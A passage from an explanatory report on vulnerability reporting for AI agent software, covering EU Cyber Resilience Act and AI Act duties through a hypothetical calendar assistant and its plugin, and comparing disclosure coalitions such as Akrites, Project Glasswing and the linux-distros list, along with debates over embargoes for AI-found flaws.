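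The Act's reporting duties started in September 2026. Most of the rest of the Act, including the duty to tell the maker of a faulty component about the fault, applies from 11 December 2027. For the 15 months in between, Brackwell must tell the authorities and its users about attacks through calbridge, but the Act doesn't require it to tell Ines.

### Which parts of an agent the Act covers

The Act covers "products with digital elements", which are software or hardware products that can connect, even indirectly, to a device or network. It applies when they are supplied in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, including free of charge. The manufacturer is whoever markets the product under their own name, even if others wrote most of the code, so Brackwell is the manufacturer of the whole Marlo installer, including calbridge.

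A product also includes its "remote data processing" if the manufacturer developed the remote software, or took responsibility for its development, and the product could not perform one of its functions without that processing.

| Part of the agent | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Marlo's desktop application, with calbridge in the installer | A product, with Brackwell as manufacturer |
| Brackwell's own servers, if the desktop application needs them | Part of that product |
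| A version of Marlo that people use only in a browser | Outside the Act |
| Tessel's framework, sold to other developers | A product, with Tessel as manufacturer |
| Orrin's model, running on Orrin's machines | Outside the Act, but Brackwell must assess the risk |
| Dayhold's hosted calendar | The same, unless Dayhold also sells an app that needs it |
| Calbridge, as Ines publishes it | Outside the Act if she doesn't make money from it |

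The rows for Orrin and Dayhold depend partly on guidance from the European Commission. Sorena's *Cyber Resilience Act*, a vendor's summary of an earlier draft of that guidance, explains that a manufacturer should treat another company's hosted service more like a third-party component than like its own remote processing. The final guidance may word this differently, but the definition in the Act supports the same reading.

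The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that software users only access remotely is outside the Act unless it supports the functionality of a product. Suppose the settings page on Marlo's web version lets a stranger run commands on Brackwell's servers. The Act covers this flaw if the desktop application also needs those servers, but not if only browser users depend on them. A separate EU law, the NIS2 Directive, covers cloud providers of medium size or larger.

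It is less clear whether the Act covers model files and agent skills. The Act defines software as computer code, while a downloadable model consists mostly of numbers and a skill may contain only written instructions. The Act would probably cover both when a company sells them as part of a program that runs them.

Ines has no duties as long as she doesn't monetise calbridge. Donations don't change this if she isn't trying to make a profit, and neither do regular releases or contributions from companies like Brackwell. Selling technical support for more than it costs her might make her a manufacturer, with the same 24-hour deadline as Brackwell.

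The Act has lighter rules for an "open-source software steward", an organisation that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use but isn't its manufacturer. The Agentic AI Foundation is probably the steward of the official MCP SDKs. Stewards must have a documented security policy, cooperate with authorities and report exploited flaws in software they help to develop. Ines can't be a steward, because only legal persons, such as companies and foundations, qualify. *Frequently Asked Questions* from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives 11 December 2027 as the date when stewards must start reporting. ENISA's earlier factsheet, *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), gave no separate date for stewards, so a foundation that read only the factsheet might have expected to start in September.

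The Act covers companies that distribute products, but not a company that only runs an online marketplace. From December 2027, distributors must tell a manufacturer without undue delay about any vulnerability they learn of in its product. Anthropic's directory supplies copies of listed plugins, so Anthropic could arguably be a distributor of the commercial ones. This duty would then partly fill a gap in the directory terms, which don't require Anthropic to tell vendors about flaws it knows of. It still wouldn't cover hosted connectors like Dayhold's.

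### Reports to the authorities under Article 14

Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. A vulnerability is "actively exploited" if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. An incident is severe if it harms, or could harm, the product's ability to protect important data or functions, or if it could put malicious code into the product or its users' systems. The Act gives the example of an attacker who inserts malicious code into the channel a manufacturer uses for security updates.

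| Stage | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | 24 hours after becoming aware |
| Fuller notice | 72 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| Final report | 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure is available | One month after the fuller notice |

A manufacturer doesn't have to report a flaw that nobody has exploited, however serious it is. Good-faith tests don't count as exploitation, so the commands OX Security ran on six live services would not have triggered the duty. The attacks Sysdig recorded on its decoy Langflow servers are harder to classify. The attackers were malicious, but Sysdig had set up the servers to attract them, so a manufacturer could dispute whether the attackers lacked the owner's permission.

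The 24 hours begin when the manufacturer "becomes aware". Addleshaw Goddard explains that, under the Commission's July 2026 guidance, this happens when an initial assessment gives the manufacturer a reasonable degree of certainty. An unverified email from a stranger therefore doesn't start the period by itself. The guidance isn't binding, but Jones Day expects the market surveillance authorities that enforce the Act to look to it for a consistent reading (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

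Manufacturers need their own records of when they became aware. *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, reports that the reporting platform had no field for this at launch for exploited vulnerabilities. In October the platform still set the deadline for the fuller notice at 48 hours after the early warning. If a company sent its warning ten hours after becoming aware, the platform would mark the next notice overdue after 58 hours, although the law allows 72. ENISA plans to correct this, and may have done so in the 4 November upgrade mentioned in its *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*.

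The duty also covers products already on the market, including those their makers no longer support. A manufacturer that knew before 11 September 2026 that attackers were exploiting a flaw doesn't have to report it. If the manufacturer learns of the attacks after that date, it must report the flaw, however old it is.

Article 14 doesn't set a deadline for repairs. The final report is due only after a corrective or mitigating measure exists, so a manufacturer that never produces one doesn't owe a final report, although the authorities can ask for interim reports.

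All reports go through ENISA's single reporting platform. The manufacturer selects the national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) of the country where it mainly takes its security decisions. A company with no EU establishment selects the CSIRT of the country where its authorised representative is based or, failing that, the country of its importer, then its distributor, then most of its users. If the manufacturer picks the wrong country, the report may be invalid and the manufacturer will have to resubmit it. ENISA normally sees the report at the same time as the chosen CSIRT. That CSIRT forwards the report to the CSIRTs of other countries where the product is available and gives market surveillance authorities the information they need.

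If the platform is down, the manufacturer should wait and report when it returns. In an emergency, the manufacturer may contact its CSIRT directly, but that doesn't replace the formal report. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre accepts emailed reports only while ENISA has officially declared the platform offline, according to the centre's publication *EU Cyber Resilience Act*.

The manufacturer must also inform the affected users, and where appropriate all users, about the flaw or incident and any steps they can take to protect themselves. The Act sets no deadline in hours for this, but if the manufacturer doesn't inform users in a timely manner, a CSIRT may do so. Anthropic's and OpenAI's directory terms leave notifying users optional.

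Authorities can fine a manufacturer up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. They can't fine small companies for missing the 24-hour deadline, or stewards for any breach. It is unclear whether they can impose these fines yet. The Act brings forward the start of Article 14 but not of Article 64, which sets the fines, so a literal reading would postpone them until December 2027. ENISA relies on the same start dates to conclude that stewards don't have to report yet. But the literal reading would also postpone the article that establishes the platform, which is already running, and Addleshaw Goddard lists the fines without mentioning a delay.

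### Duties towards component makers from December 2027

Article 13(5) requires manufacturers to take care that third-party components don't compromise the security of their products. Suggested checks include reviewing a component's history of security updates, searching vulnerability databases, running extra tests and looking for a CE marking, by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets EU rules. Tessel's framework should eventually carry one, but Calbridge won't, so Brackwell would have to rely on the other checks for Calbridge.

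Under Article 13(6), a manufacturer that identifies a vulnerability in a component must report it to whoever makes or maintains the component, and repair the flaw in its own product. If it has written a fix, it must share the code or documentation. *Get Ready*, a guide by Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, notes that the Act sets no strict deadline or format for telling suppliers, and confirms that this duty starts in December 2027. Ines will be free to ignore the report and reject the patch. She may also receive the same report from every company that includes calbridge in a product, perhaps with a different patch each time.

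These duties don't apply to a version of Marlo that Brackwell placed on the market before 11 December 2027, unless Brackwell substantially modifies it after that date. A security update usually doesn't count as a substantial modification.

Part II of Annex I adds general requirements for handling vulnerabilities. They last for the product's support period, which is at least five years unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Manufacturers must:

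- keep a machine-readable SBOM, or list of components, that covers at least the product's top-level dependencies;
- repair vulnerabilities "without delay", in relation to the risk, and separate security updates from new features where feasible;
- test the product's security regularly;
- publish information about a flaw once they have released a fix;
- adopt and enforce a policy on coordinated vulnerability disclosure;
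- provide a contact address for vulnerability reports and help people share information about flaws in third-party components;
- distribute updates securely, and automatically where applicable;
- provide security updates promptly, with an advisory and normally free of charge.

Several of the vendors described earlier, including those where Piao and colleagues found no reporting channel, would have to change their practices for any product they supply in the EU. Fixing a vulnerability without announcing it, as happened with OpenCode, would also break the rules, although a manufacturer can justify delaying publication until users have had a chance to install the fix.

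Other requirements are weaker. Marlo's SBOM would have to list calbridge but not the packages calbridge uses, and Brackwell wouldn't have to publish the list. "Without delay" is about as vague as the "reasonable timeframes" in Anthropic's directory policy, though under the Act a public authority can decide what it means and impose a fine. Technical standards could add detail, but according to cyberresilienceact.eu, the EU had not formally recognised any for this purpose by late July 2026.

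### An attack through calbridge in February 2028

Suppose Brackwell makes its security decisions in Dublin and releases a new version of Marlo in Ireland, France and Germany in January 2028. At 09:00 on Monday 7 February, a customer reports a strange file that appeared after an invitation arrived. By 15:00 Brackwell's engineers have matched the file to an attack through calbridge and are reasonably certain of the cause. On 9 February they switch off attachments remotely, and on 17 February they release a repaired version.

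| Message | Recipient | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Irish CSIRT and ENISA | Tuesday 8 February, 15:00 | September 2026 |
| Fuller notice | Irish CSIRT and ENISA | Thursday 10 February, 15:00 | September 2026 |
| Irish CSIRT forwards the report | French and German CSIRTs | Without delay | September 2026 |
| Warning and advice | Affected users, perhaps all users | No fixed number of hours | September 2026 |
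| Report of the flaw | Ines | When Brackwell identifies the flaw | December 2027 |
| Any fix that Brackwell writes for calbridge | Ines | No fixed number of hours | December 2027 |
| Public information about the repaired flaw | Users and the public | Once the update is available | December 2027 |
| Final report | Irish CSIRT and ENISA | 23 February or 2 March | September 2026 |

The final report has two possible due dates because the 14 days run from a "corrective or mitigating measure". Switching off attachments is a mitigating measure, so 23 February is the safer date, while counting from the repaired version gives 2 March. If the attackers had instead put malicious code into Marlo's update channel, the attack would have been a severe incident, and a fuller notice on 10 February would have made Brackwell's final report due a month later, on 10 March.

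According to Werry and colleagues' list of the platform's fields, Brackwell's early warning needs to include only the manufacturer's name, the product and, if known, the countries where it is available. A description of the vulnerability and the exploit is optional until the 72-hour notice.

Other companies that bundle calbridge may have nothing to report. Addleshaw Goddard explains that a manufacturer must report a flaw in a third-party component only if attackers have exploited it in the manufacturer's own product. The Act doesn't require Brackwell to warn those companies, so they may first hear of the flaw from a public advisory. If the attackers reached personal data, Brackwell may also have to notify a data protection authority within 72 hours.

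### What a supplier contract needs to provide

In the example, Brackwell learned of the attack from one of its customers. Suppose instead that the flaw is in Tessel's framework and Tessel sees the first sign of an attack at 18:00 on Friday 4 February. Under a 48-hour clause like the one OpenAI uses for incidents at its suppliers, Tessel could wait until Sunday evening to tell Brackwell. Brackwell probably wouldn't miss its legal deadline, because its 24 hours start only when it becomes aware of the attack. But Marlo's users would have been exposed for two days without a warning, and Brackwell's 24 hours might begin on a Sunday night.

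Tessel has its own duty to report to the authorities as the framework's manufacturer. It must also inform affected users, which should include Brackwell, but not within a fixed number of hours. Addleshaw Goddard therefore advises manufacturers to require suppliers to give notice early enough for them to meet the Act's deadlines. Brackwell's contract with Tessel could require:

- notice within 12 hours of the first credible sign of an attack, even if Tessel hasn't finished investigating;
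- delivery to an address that somebody at Brackwell reads at weekends;
- the affected versions and any evidence that attackers used the flaw in Marlo;
- an engineer who can answer questions until Brackwell has sent its 72-hour notice;
- permission to pass the information to authorities and users despite any confidentiality clause or embargo;
- direct notice to Brackwell from Tessel's own suppliers;
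- notice on the day a fix or workaround becomes available, because this may start the 14 days.

The 12-hour limit is an example, since the Act doesn't set one for suppliers. The evidence is probably the hardest item to get. Tessel may know only that attackers have exploited the flaw in its framework somewhere, while Brackwell has to report only if they have used it in Marlo. Tessel should therefore send enough technical detail for Brackwell to search its own logs. Agreements with finders need the same exception for legally required reports, because a private embargo doesn't suspend the 24-hour deadline. Brackwell can't get any of these promises from Ines, so it has to watch for attacks on calbridge itself.

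### The risk of collecting reports in one place

While the EU was negotiating the Act, dozens of security specialists objected in an October 2023 open letter that these reports would give many government bodies access to details of unpatched flaws. A spy or criminal who broke into one of those bodies, or into the platform, could learn of unfixed flaws that were known to be exploitable. A government could also be tempted to keep the information for its own surveillance.

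The risk is smaller partly because somebody is already exploiting every flaw on the list. The early warning can omit technical details, and even the fuller notice need only describe the general nature of the flaw and the exploit. The Act also requires strict handling of information about unpatched flaws, with access limited to those who need to know. But a flaw is much more dangerous when many groups of attackers know about it than when only one does. Even a general description could be enough for attackers to exploit a small program like calbridge, since Langflow's attackers built a working exploit from a public advisory within a day.

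To address this risk, the Act lets the CSIRT that first receives a report delay sharing it with other countries' CSIRTs in exceptional circumstances, especially if the manufacturer asks. The delay may last only as long as strictly necessary. Acceptable reasons include an ongoing coordinated disclosure or a fix the manufacturer expects to release soon. The CSIRT must immediately tell ENISA why it is delaying the report and when it expects to share it. If the CSIRT had already learned of the exploited flaw through a coordinated disclosure, it may wait until the parties to that disclosure consent. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, the Commission adopted more detailed conditions for these delays on 11 December 2025.

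A stricter rule limits what ENISA itself receives. The manufacturer must indicate in its 72-hour notice that at least one of three grounds applies:

- as far as anyone knows, attackers have exploited the flaw only in the country of the CSIRT that received the report;
- sharing the report would harm that country's essential interests;
- sharing it would create an imminent high security risk.

ENISA then learns only that the manufacturer has filed a report and raised security grounds, which product the report concerns, and the general nature of the exploit. If ENISA suspects a risk to the wider EU market, it must recommend that the CSIRT share everything. The manufacturer invokes this rule in its second notice. ENISA normally sees the first notice at once, so the manufacturer would be wise to leave sensitive details out of it. None of these rules gives the manufacturer more time to report.

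ENISA doesn't say in its October answers or on its platform page how many reports have arrived. In the October update, it added advice for companies that had filed a report by mistake and explained why it might contact a manufacturer after a report, which suggests that at least some had come in. ENISA's first report on trends is due by 11 September 2028. The Commission must assess by the same date how well the platform works and how delays have affected the sharing of reports.

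The Act lets anyone report a vulnerability voluntarily, including one that nobody has exploited, but ENISA hasn't yet added voluntary reporting to the platform. For now, the person who found the calbridge flaw would have to contact a national CSIRT directly.

### Written agreements under the EU AI Act

Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act deals with suppliers more directly. It applies to high-risk AI systems, such as many of those employers use to select job applicants. The provider of such a system must have a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, tool, service, component or process for it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the AI Act.

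Marlo would probably not be high-risk under the AI Act as a calendar assistant. If Brackwell used the same components in an agent that ranks job applicants, it would need agreements with Orrin and Tessel under Article 25(4). That article includes hosted services, so it would cover Orrin's model even though the Cyber Resilience Act does not treat the model as a product. The article doesn't mention vulnerability reports or set any deadlines. But high-risk systems must meet cybersecurity requirements, and Brackwell could hardly meet them without hearing about flaws in the model, so a duty to report those flaws would fit naturally into the agreement.

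Suppliers that make tools, services, processes or components available to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they are supplying a general-purpose AI model. Ines would therefore not need an agreement for calbridge, but Orrin would need one even if it released its model under an open licence.

The AI Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Companies should therefore check the Act as amended before relying on the original date.

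## Shared coordination and secrecy in Akrites and Project Glasswing

None of the contracts, policies and laws described so far prevents ten companies from sending Ines the same report. Larger projects already receive many duplicates. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) quotes Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. In May 2026 he called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. The team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, used to receive about nine reports and enquiries a month and now receives roughly 70.

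Some companies now deal with such flaws in closed groups. Akrites is a coordinating group that organisations join, while Project Glasswing is based on contracts between Anthropic and organisations it selected. Ines belongs to neither, so she isn't bound by any date they set.

### Akrites' four steps

The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts many large open-source projects, launched Akrites on 25 June with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and about 15 other organisations, including banks and telecoms companies. A shared security incident response team carries out the four steps of the Akrites process: intake, removal of duplicates and validation, repair, and synchronised disclosure.

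If four members found the attachment flaw in calbridge in the same week, Ines would ideally get a single confirmed report from this team, with a proposed patch. The fix would go into her own repository on her terms, and everybody would learn of it at the same time.

It is less clear when Ines would first hear of the flaw. Perron (2026), who directs the response team, says the team won't pass on unprocessed findings and will by default have a patch ready before any disclosure. He also says it will try to involve maintainers early in developing fixes. As with Anthropic's own reviews, any deadline that starts when Ines receives the report would not count the time spent preparing it.

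Removing duplicates solves only part of the problem. About two months after the launch, Christopher Robinson, Akrites' chief technology officer, had received thousands of reports and estimated that 30% were duplicates, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*. If OpenSSL had the same share, removing duplicates would cut its 70 monthly messages to 49, still more than five times the old number. Reducing the workload further would require filtering out false reports and sending patches with the real ones.

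The team's software builds on VINCE, a case-management system that CERT/CC developed in 2020. Akrites has added language models that spot duplicates and draft patches. In TFiR's *AI Finds Open Source Vulnerabilities in Hours*, Robinson says he prefers open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, partly because with them he doesn't have to worry about revealing an unpatched flaw to a shared commercial service.

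### Members, deadlines and results

Infosecurity Magazine reports that each member must lend Akrites between one and ten engineers and pay a fee that depends on whether it joins as an Associate, General or Premier member. The founders' open letter, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, describes a looser requirement, under which participants can supply engineers, work on fixes or pay for people who do. A company of Brackwell's size might struggle to spare even one engineer.

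It is unclear whether the tiers' different benefits include earlier news of a flaw. The founders promise to help secure critical infrastructure before attackers can exploit it, and to measure success by how many systems run a fix rather than how many fixes come out. That could mean early access for banks and power companies. A calendar assistant is not critical infrastructure, so Brackwell would probably still learn of the calbridge flaw from the public advisory.

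Neither the launch announcement nor the letter sets a time limit for acknowledging a report, fixing a flaw or ending an embargo. They promise only that fixes for unmaintained packages will reach people "in a timely fashion". Members also have their own policies. From January 2027, Anthropic will normally publish serious flaws after 30 days, but it is unclear whether that deadline would apply to a flaw it had handed to Akrites.

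Robinson expected the platform to start taking automated reports in September. Akrites does not appear to have published any results since then. One baseline comes from the launch, when Varun Badhwar of Endor Labs, a founding member, said that maintainers had patched fewer than 5% of the thousands of validated open-source flaws found in recent months. A useful first report from Akrites would give the percentage of the flaws it has handled that have been patched, along with the age of the flaws.

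Akrites covers "critical" open-source software, and its launch documents don't mention agent frameworks or MCP servers. The official MCP SDKs would be reasonable candidates because so many products depend on them. Calbridge is probably too small to qualify. Dayhold's hosted service and Orrin's model are out of scope unless their makers release them as open source.

### When a project has no maintainer

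If a critical package has no active maintainer, Akrites will act as "maintainer of last resort" and publish a fix for the latest version. This plan alarmed some developers. On oss-security, a public mailing list about flaws in open-source software, one participant had heard that Akrites would take over any project that didn't fix its flaws fast enough. Wheeler (2026), who works at the Linux Foundation but not on Akrites, replied by quoting the announcement, which limits the role to packages that nobody maintains.

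The announcement doesn't define "active", however. Ines clearly qualifies, because she answered her report within three days. LangFlow is a harder case, because its maintainers were slow to acknowledge OX Security's report. A finder might have called the project unresponsive, but its maintainers would have been astonished to see someone else publish a fix.

The role could matter a great deal for agents because many popular MCP servers no longer have active maintainers, but Akrites would first have to consider those servers critical. Robinson told TFiR that, in the longer term, Akrites will try to find stewards for abandoned projects.

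### The linux-distros list

Linux distributions are complete operating systems assembled from thousands of open-source packages. For years, their makers have shared details of flaws that are not yet public through a private mailing list called linux-distros. A related list, distros, also includes makers of other Unix-like systems. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets out the rules for both.

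To join the list, a distribution must have users outside its own organisation and a public record, at least a year long, of releasing security fixes within 10 days of a flaw becoming public. It normally can't be just a rebuild of another distribution. Someone already on the list, or an unaffiliated person with years of activity on oss-security, must vouch for the applicant. Each application is discussed in public. Members must also share the work of running the list.

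Embargoes on the list can last at most 14 days, and preferably fewer than seven. Such short periods are realistic because reporters are expected to contact the software's developers first and come to the list when a fix is ready or nearly ready. Reporters must propose a publication date in their first message to the list. Once the embargo ends, they must post enough detail on oss-security for non-members to fix the flaw too, but they may withhold working attack code for a while.

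Members may use the information only to prepare fixes for their users and, in rare cases, to protect their own essential systems. Unless the reporter agrees, they may not tell customers or colleagues outside the team, or release the fix, even without saying what it fixes. A member that leaks information must alert the reporter and the list at once, investigate, and explain how it will prevent another leak.

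Brackwell can't join linux-distros because it doesn't make an operating system, but a similar list for companies that build agents would have helped it. If Ines had sent her finished fix to such a list on 20 April, a 14-day embargo would have ended on 4 May, the day Brackwell shipped its update. Attackers would have had no advisory to read while Brackwell was testing, though some customers would still have been exposed until they installed the update on 25 May.

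### Do the two duplicate each other?

In August 2026, Veli (2026) wrote on oss-security, in *Re: Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking*, that Akrites seemed to do much the same as the distros list, and warned that parallel processes would fragment the community. Coopersmith (2026), an engineer at Oracle, disagreed, explaining that the list serves only the last of Akrites' four steps, when a project has already confirmed and fixed a flaw and distributions need time to prepare their packages. He hoped Akrites would use the existing list for that step instead of creating a new forum, but accepted that software outside the usual distributions might need a different process. Perron replied the same day that Coopersmith had described the steps correctly and that Akrites was already looking into working with the list.

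Coopersmith's answer means that if Akrites sends its fixes through the list, the 14-day limit will apply to that last step. The time spent on validation and repair will still have no limit.

Veli's worry is more convincing when applied to the other new coalitions. Poireault counts at least five, including Akrites, that companies and foundations announced within about two months. In July, the US government added Gold Eagle, a programme meant to create a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure. If three of these groups each held a report about calbridge, Ines would again have to read duplicates. The flaw would also be more likely to leak, a risk that Akrites' founders warn about.

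### Project Glasswing's sharing rules

Akrites grew partly out of Project Glasswing. Robinson told TFiR that Glasswing and a similar OpenAI programme gave organisations access to models that found dozens, hundreds or potentially thousands of flaws in open-source projects. Many of those organisations had never needed to pass on so many findings. Quincy Castro of the software company Chainguard told Poireault that banks had found flaws they were "not equipped to fix".

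Anthropic announced Glasswing on 7 April 2026, together with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not release to the public. Anthropic gave access to launch partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

At first, partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that findings went to Anthropic rather than to other defenders. If so, a partner that found the attachment flaw could not have warned Brackwell directly, but it could have told Anthropic, which could then have reported the flaw to Ines under its own disclosure policy.

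Glasswing partners asked for the confidentiality terms in their agreements, according to an Anthropic spokesperson quoted in Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Allows Glasswing Partners to Share Mythos-Based Findings* (2026). The spokesperson also said there was "never a specific Glasswing NDA" (non-disclosure agreement). Quartz reported that the partners worried about exposing sensitive findings and about attracting attackers if their involvement became known. The second worry is a good reason to keep a partner's name secret, but a poor reason to stop that partner from warning others who run the same software.

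Anthropic loosened the terms in May 2026, saying that the programme had matured and that wider sharing would do more for defence. Lawmakers and others had also complained that the restrictions put smaller organisations at a disadvantage. Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent risks. Quartz reported that Anthropic had begun sending partners the new terms the week before his letter, so the letter can't have prompted the change.

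Partners may now reveal that they take part, and may share findings, tools, best practices and code. They can share them with:

- security teams at other companies and industry bodies;
- regulators and other government agencies;
- open-source maintainers;
- the press and the public.

Any sharing must follow responsible-disclosure norms. The Next Web interprets these as including reasonable time for patching and limiting details that would help attackers, but the norms don't specify a number of days.

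The new terms allow partners to warn others but don't require it. A partner that finds the calbridge flaw may tell Ines, Brackwell or nobody. OpenAI's directory terms are stricter on this point because they require app developers to report flaws they discover in their own services. Access also remains unequal. US banks in the programme have passed findings to smaller banks, which depend on what the partners choose to share and when.

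| | linux-distros | Akrites | Project Glasswing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Linux distributions with a record of fast fixes | Organisations that contribute engineers and fees | Organisations that Anthropic selected |
| Stage | Preparing updates once a fix exists | Intake to publication | Finding flaws |
| Longest embargo | 14 days | None published | No fixed number of days |
| What outsiders get | Enough public detail to repair the flaw | Fixes in the original project | Whatever a partner decides to share |

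### The PHP embargo

The repair of the two PHP flaws that Calif and Wiz reported showed how hard it is to keep a large embargo. *PHP2Shell* (Moussouris, 2026) describes the sequence of events.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif reports the first flaw |
| 24 August | Wiz sends its report |
| 18 September | OpenAI independently reports the same root cause, with further ways to attack it |
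| 20 October | The CVE numbers leak, PHP brings its release forward by a day, and Calif posts a demonstration video by mistake |
| 21 October, 07:41 UTC | Chainguard publishes software containing the fix, more than six hours before the planned release |
| 21 October | PHP releases the fix |

Chainguard, a founding member of Akrites, had received the patch under embargo as a distributor. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said he shipped the patch early because attackers were already exploiting the flaws. The PHP Foundation called the early release a unilateral break of the embargo and said it had found no working public exploit. Lorenc stood by the decision but apologised for the extra stress on PHP's maintainers. It is unclear whether Chainguard had received the patch through linux-distros, whose rules normally forbid such a release.

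The two sides disagreed about whether attacks had begun, which an embargo agreement could have assigned someone to decide. Many agreements let the parties publish early once attacks begin, but that is of little use if each party can decide for itself that they have begun. A better clause would name who decides and give the others an hour or two to object.

The embargo held for ten weeks, which gave PHP's engineers time to repair every supported version, but it didn't protect anyone who then failed to update. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a Linux Foundation body, makes this point about the release in *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026), noting that PHP runs roughly 70% of websites whose server-side language is known. OpenSSF wants governments to pay for repair and testing as well as for finding flaws.

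### Whether embargoes still make sense

Jeremy Stanley coordinates vulnerability reports for several large open-source projects. In April 2026 he asked oss-security whether a flaw found with a language model was worth keeping secret, since others could presumably find it the same way. Stanley (2026), in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, also gave practical reasons for going public at once. His projects had so many private reports that embargoes were being broken by accident before fixes were ready, and developers were pasting secret details into public AI services to save time. Making the reports public would also let more people help with fixes.

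Jonathan Corbet, who edits the Linux news site LWN, raised a similar objection to Akrites. He argued that flaws language models can discover aren't really secret, and that treating them as secret might slow the fixes.

In the April discussion, Dahlman (2026) replied that it depends on how much the discovery cost. He said a flaw that a small free model finds on a desktop computer is very different from one that cost Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars to find. He also argued that AI had reduced the cost of finding flaws much faster than the cost of fixing them, so dropping embargoes would only interrupt maintainers more often. Other colleagues told Stanley that new information took about six months to enter a public model, longer than his projects' 90-day maximum embargo. Someone also replied to Corbet that once the easy flaws are gone, even the best models need guidance from somebody who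 knows the project.

The PHP case supports the critics on speed. Wiz's report arrived 13 days after Calif's. Lorenc said his own team used a frontier model to find the same flaws the night a researcher mentioned that a PHP flaw was coming. These were specialist teams, and Lorenc's had a hint, so the case doesn't show that anyone with a subscription could have done it. But the attackers who matter most are specialists too, and Dahlman's argument about cost gets weaker whenever a cheaper model matches the expensive ones. Robinson, who runs the technical side of a project that relies on confidentiality, thinks a second finder may now need only hours to find the same flaw.

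Secrecy is also harder to keep when the fix is visible. In *vulnerability embargos are dead*, Jericho (2026) describes a Linux kernel embargo that failed in May 2026 after a researcher noticed the change that fixed the flaw. With a few exceptions, the linux-distros rules already treat a flaw as public once its fix is in a public repository.

Another defence of embargoes is that users need time to update. Anthropic gave this reason in its first progress report on Glasswing for waiting to disclose vulnerabilities after they are patched. It is a good reason to delay publishing technical details once a fix is out, but a much weaker reason for secrecy before then, when users have nothing to install. Early publication might even help users who can disconnect the faulty component.

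On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies did not name the affected algorithms and will not publish their methods.

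A short embargo is still easy to defend for calbridge. Ines can write the small fix without many helpers, while a public report would endanger people who had never heard of her program. The case for the embargo weakens with each week she doesn't start on the fix. If she stopped work altogether, telling Brackwell privately would protect most of Marlo's users without alerting attackers. Customers of the other companies that bundle calbridge would be protected only if somebody knew to warn those companies too.
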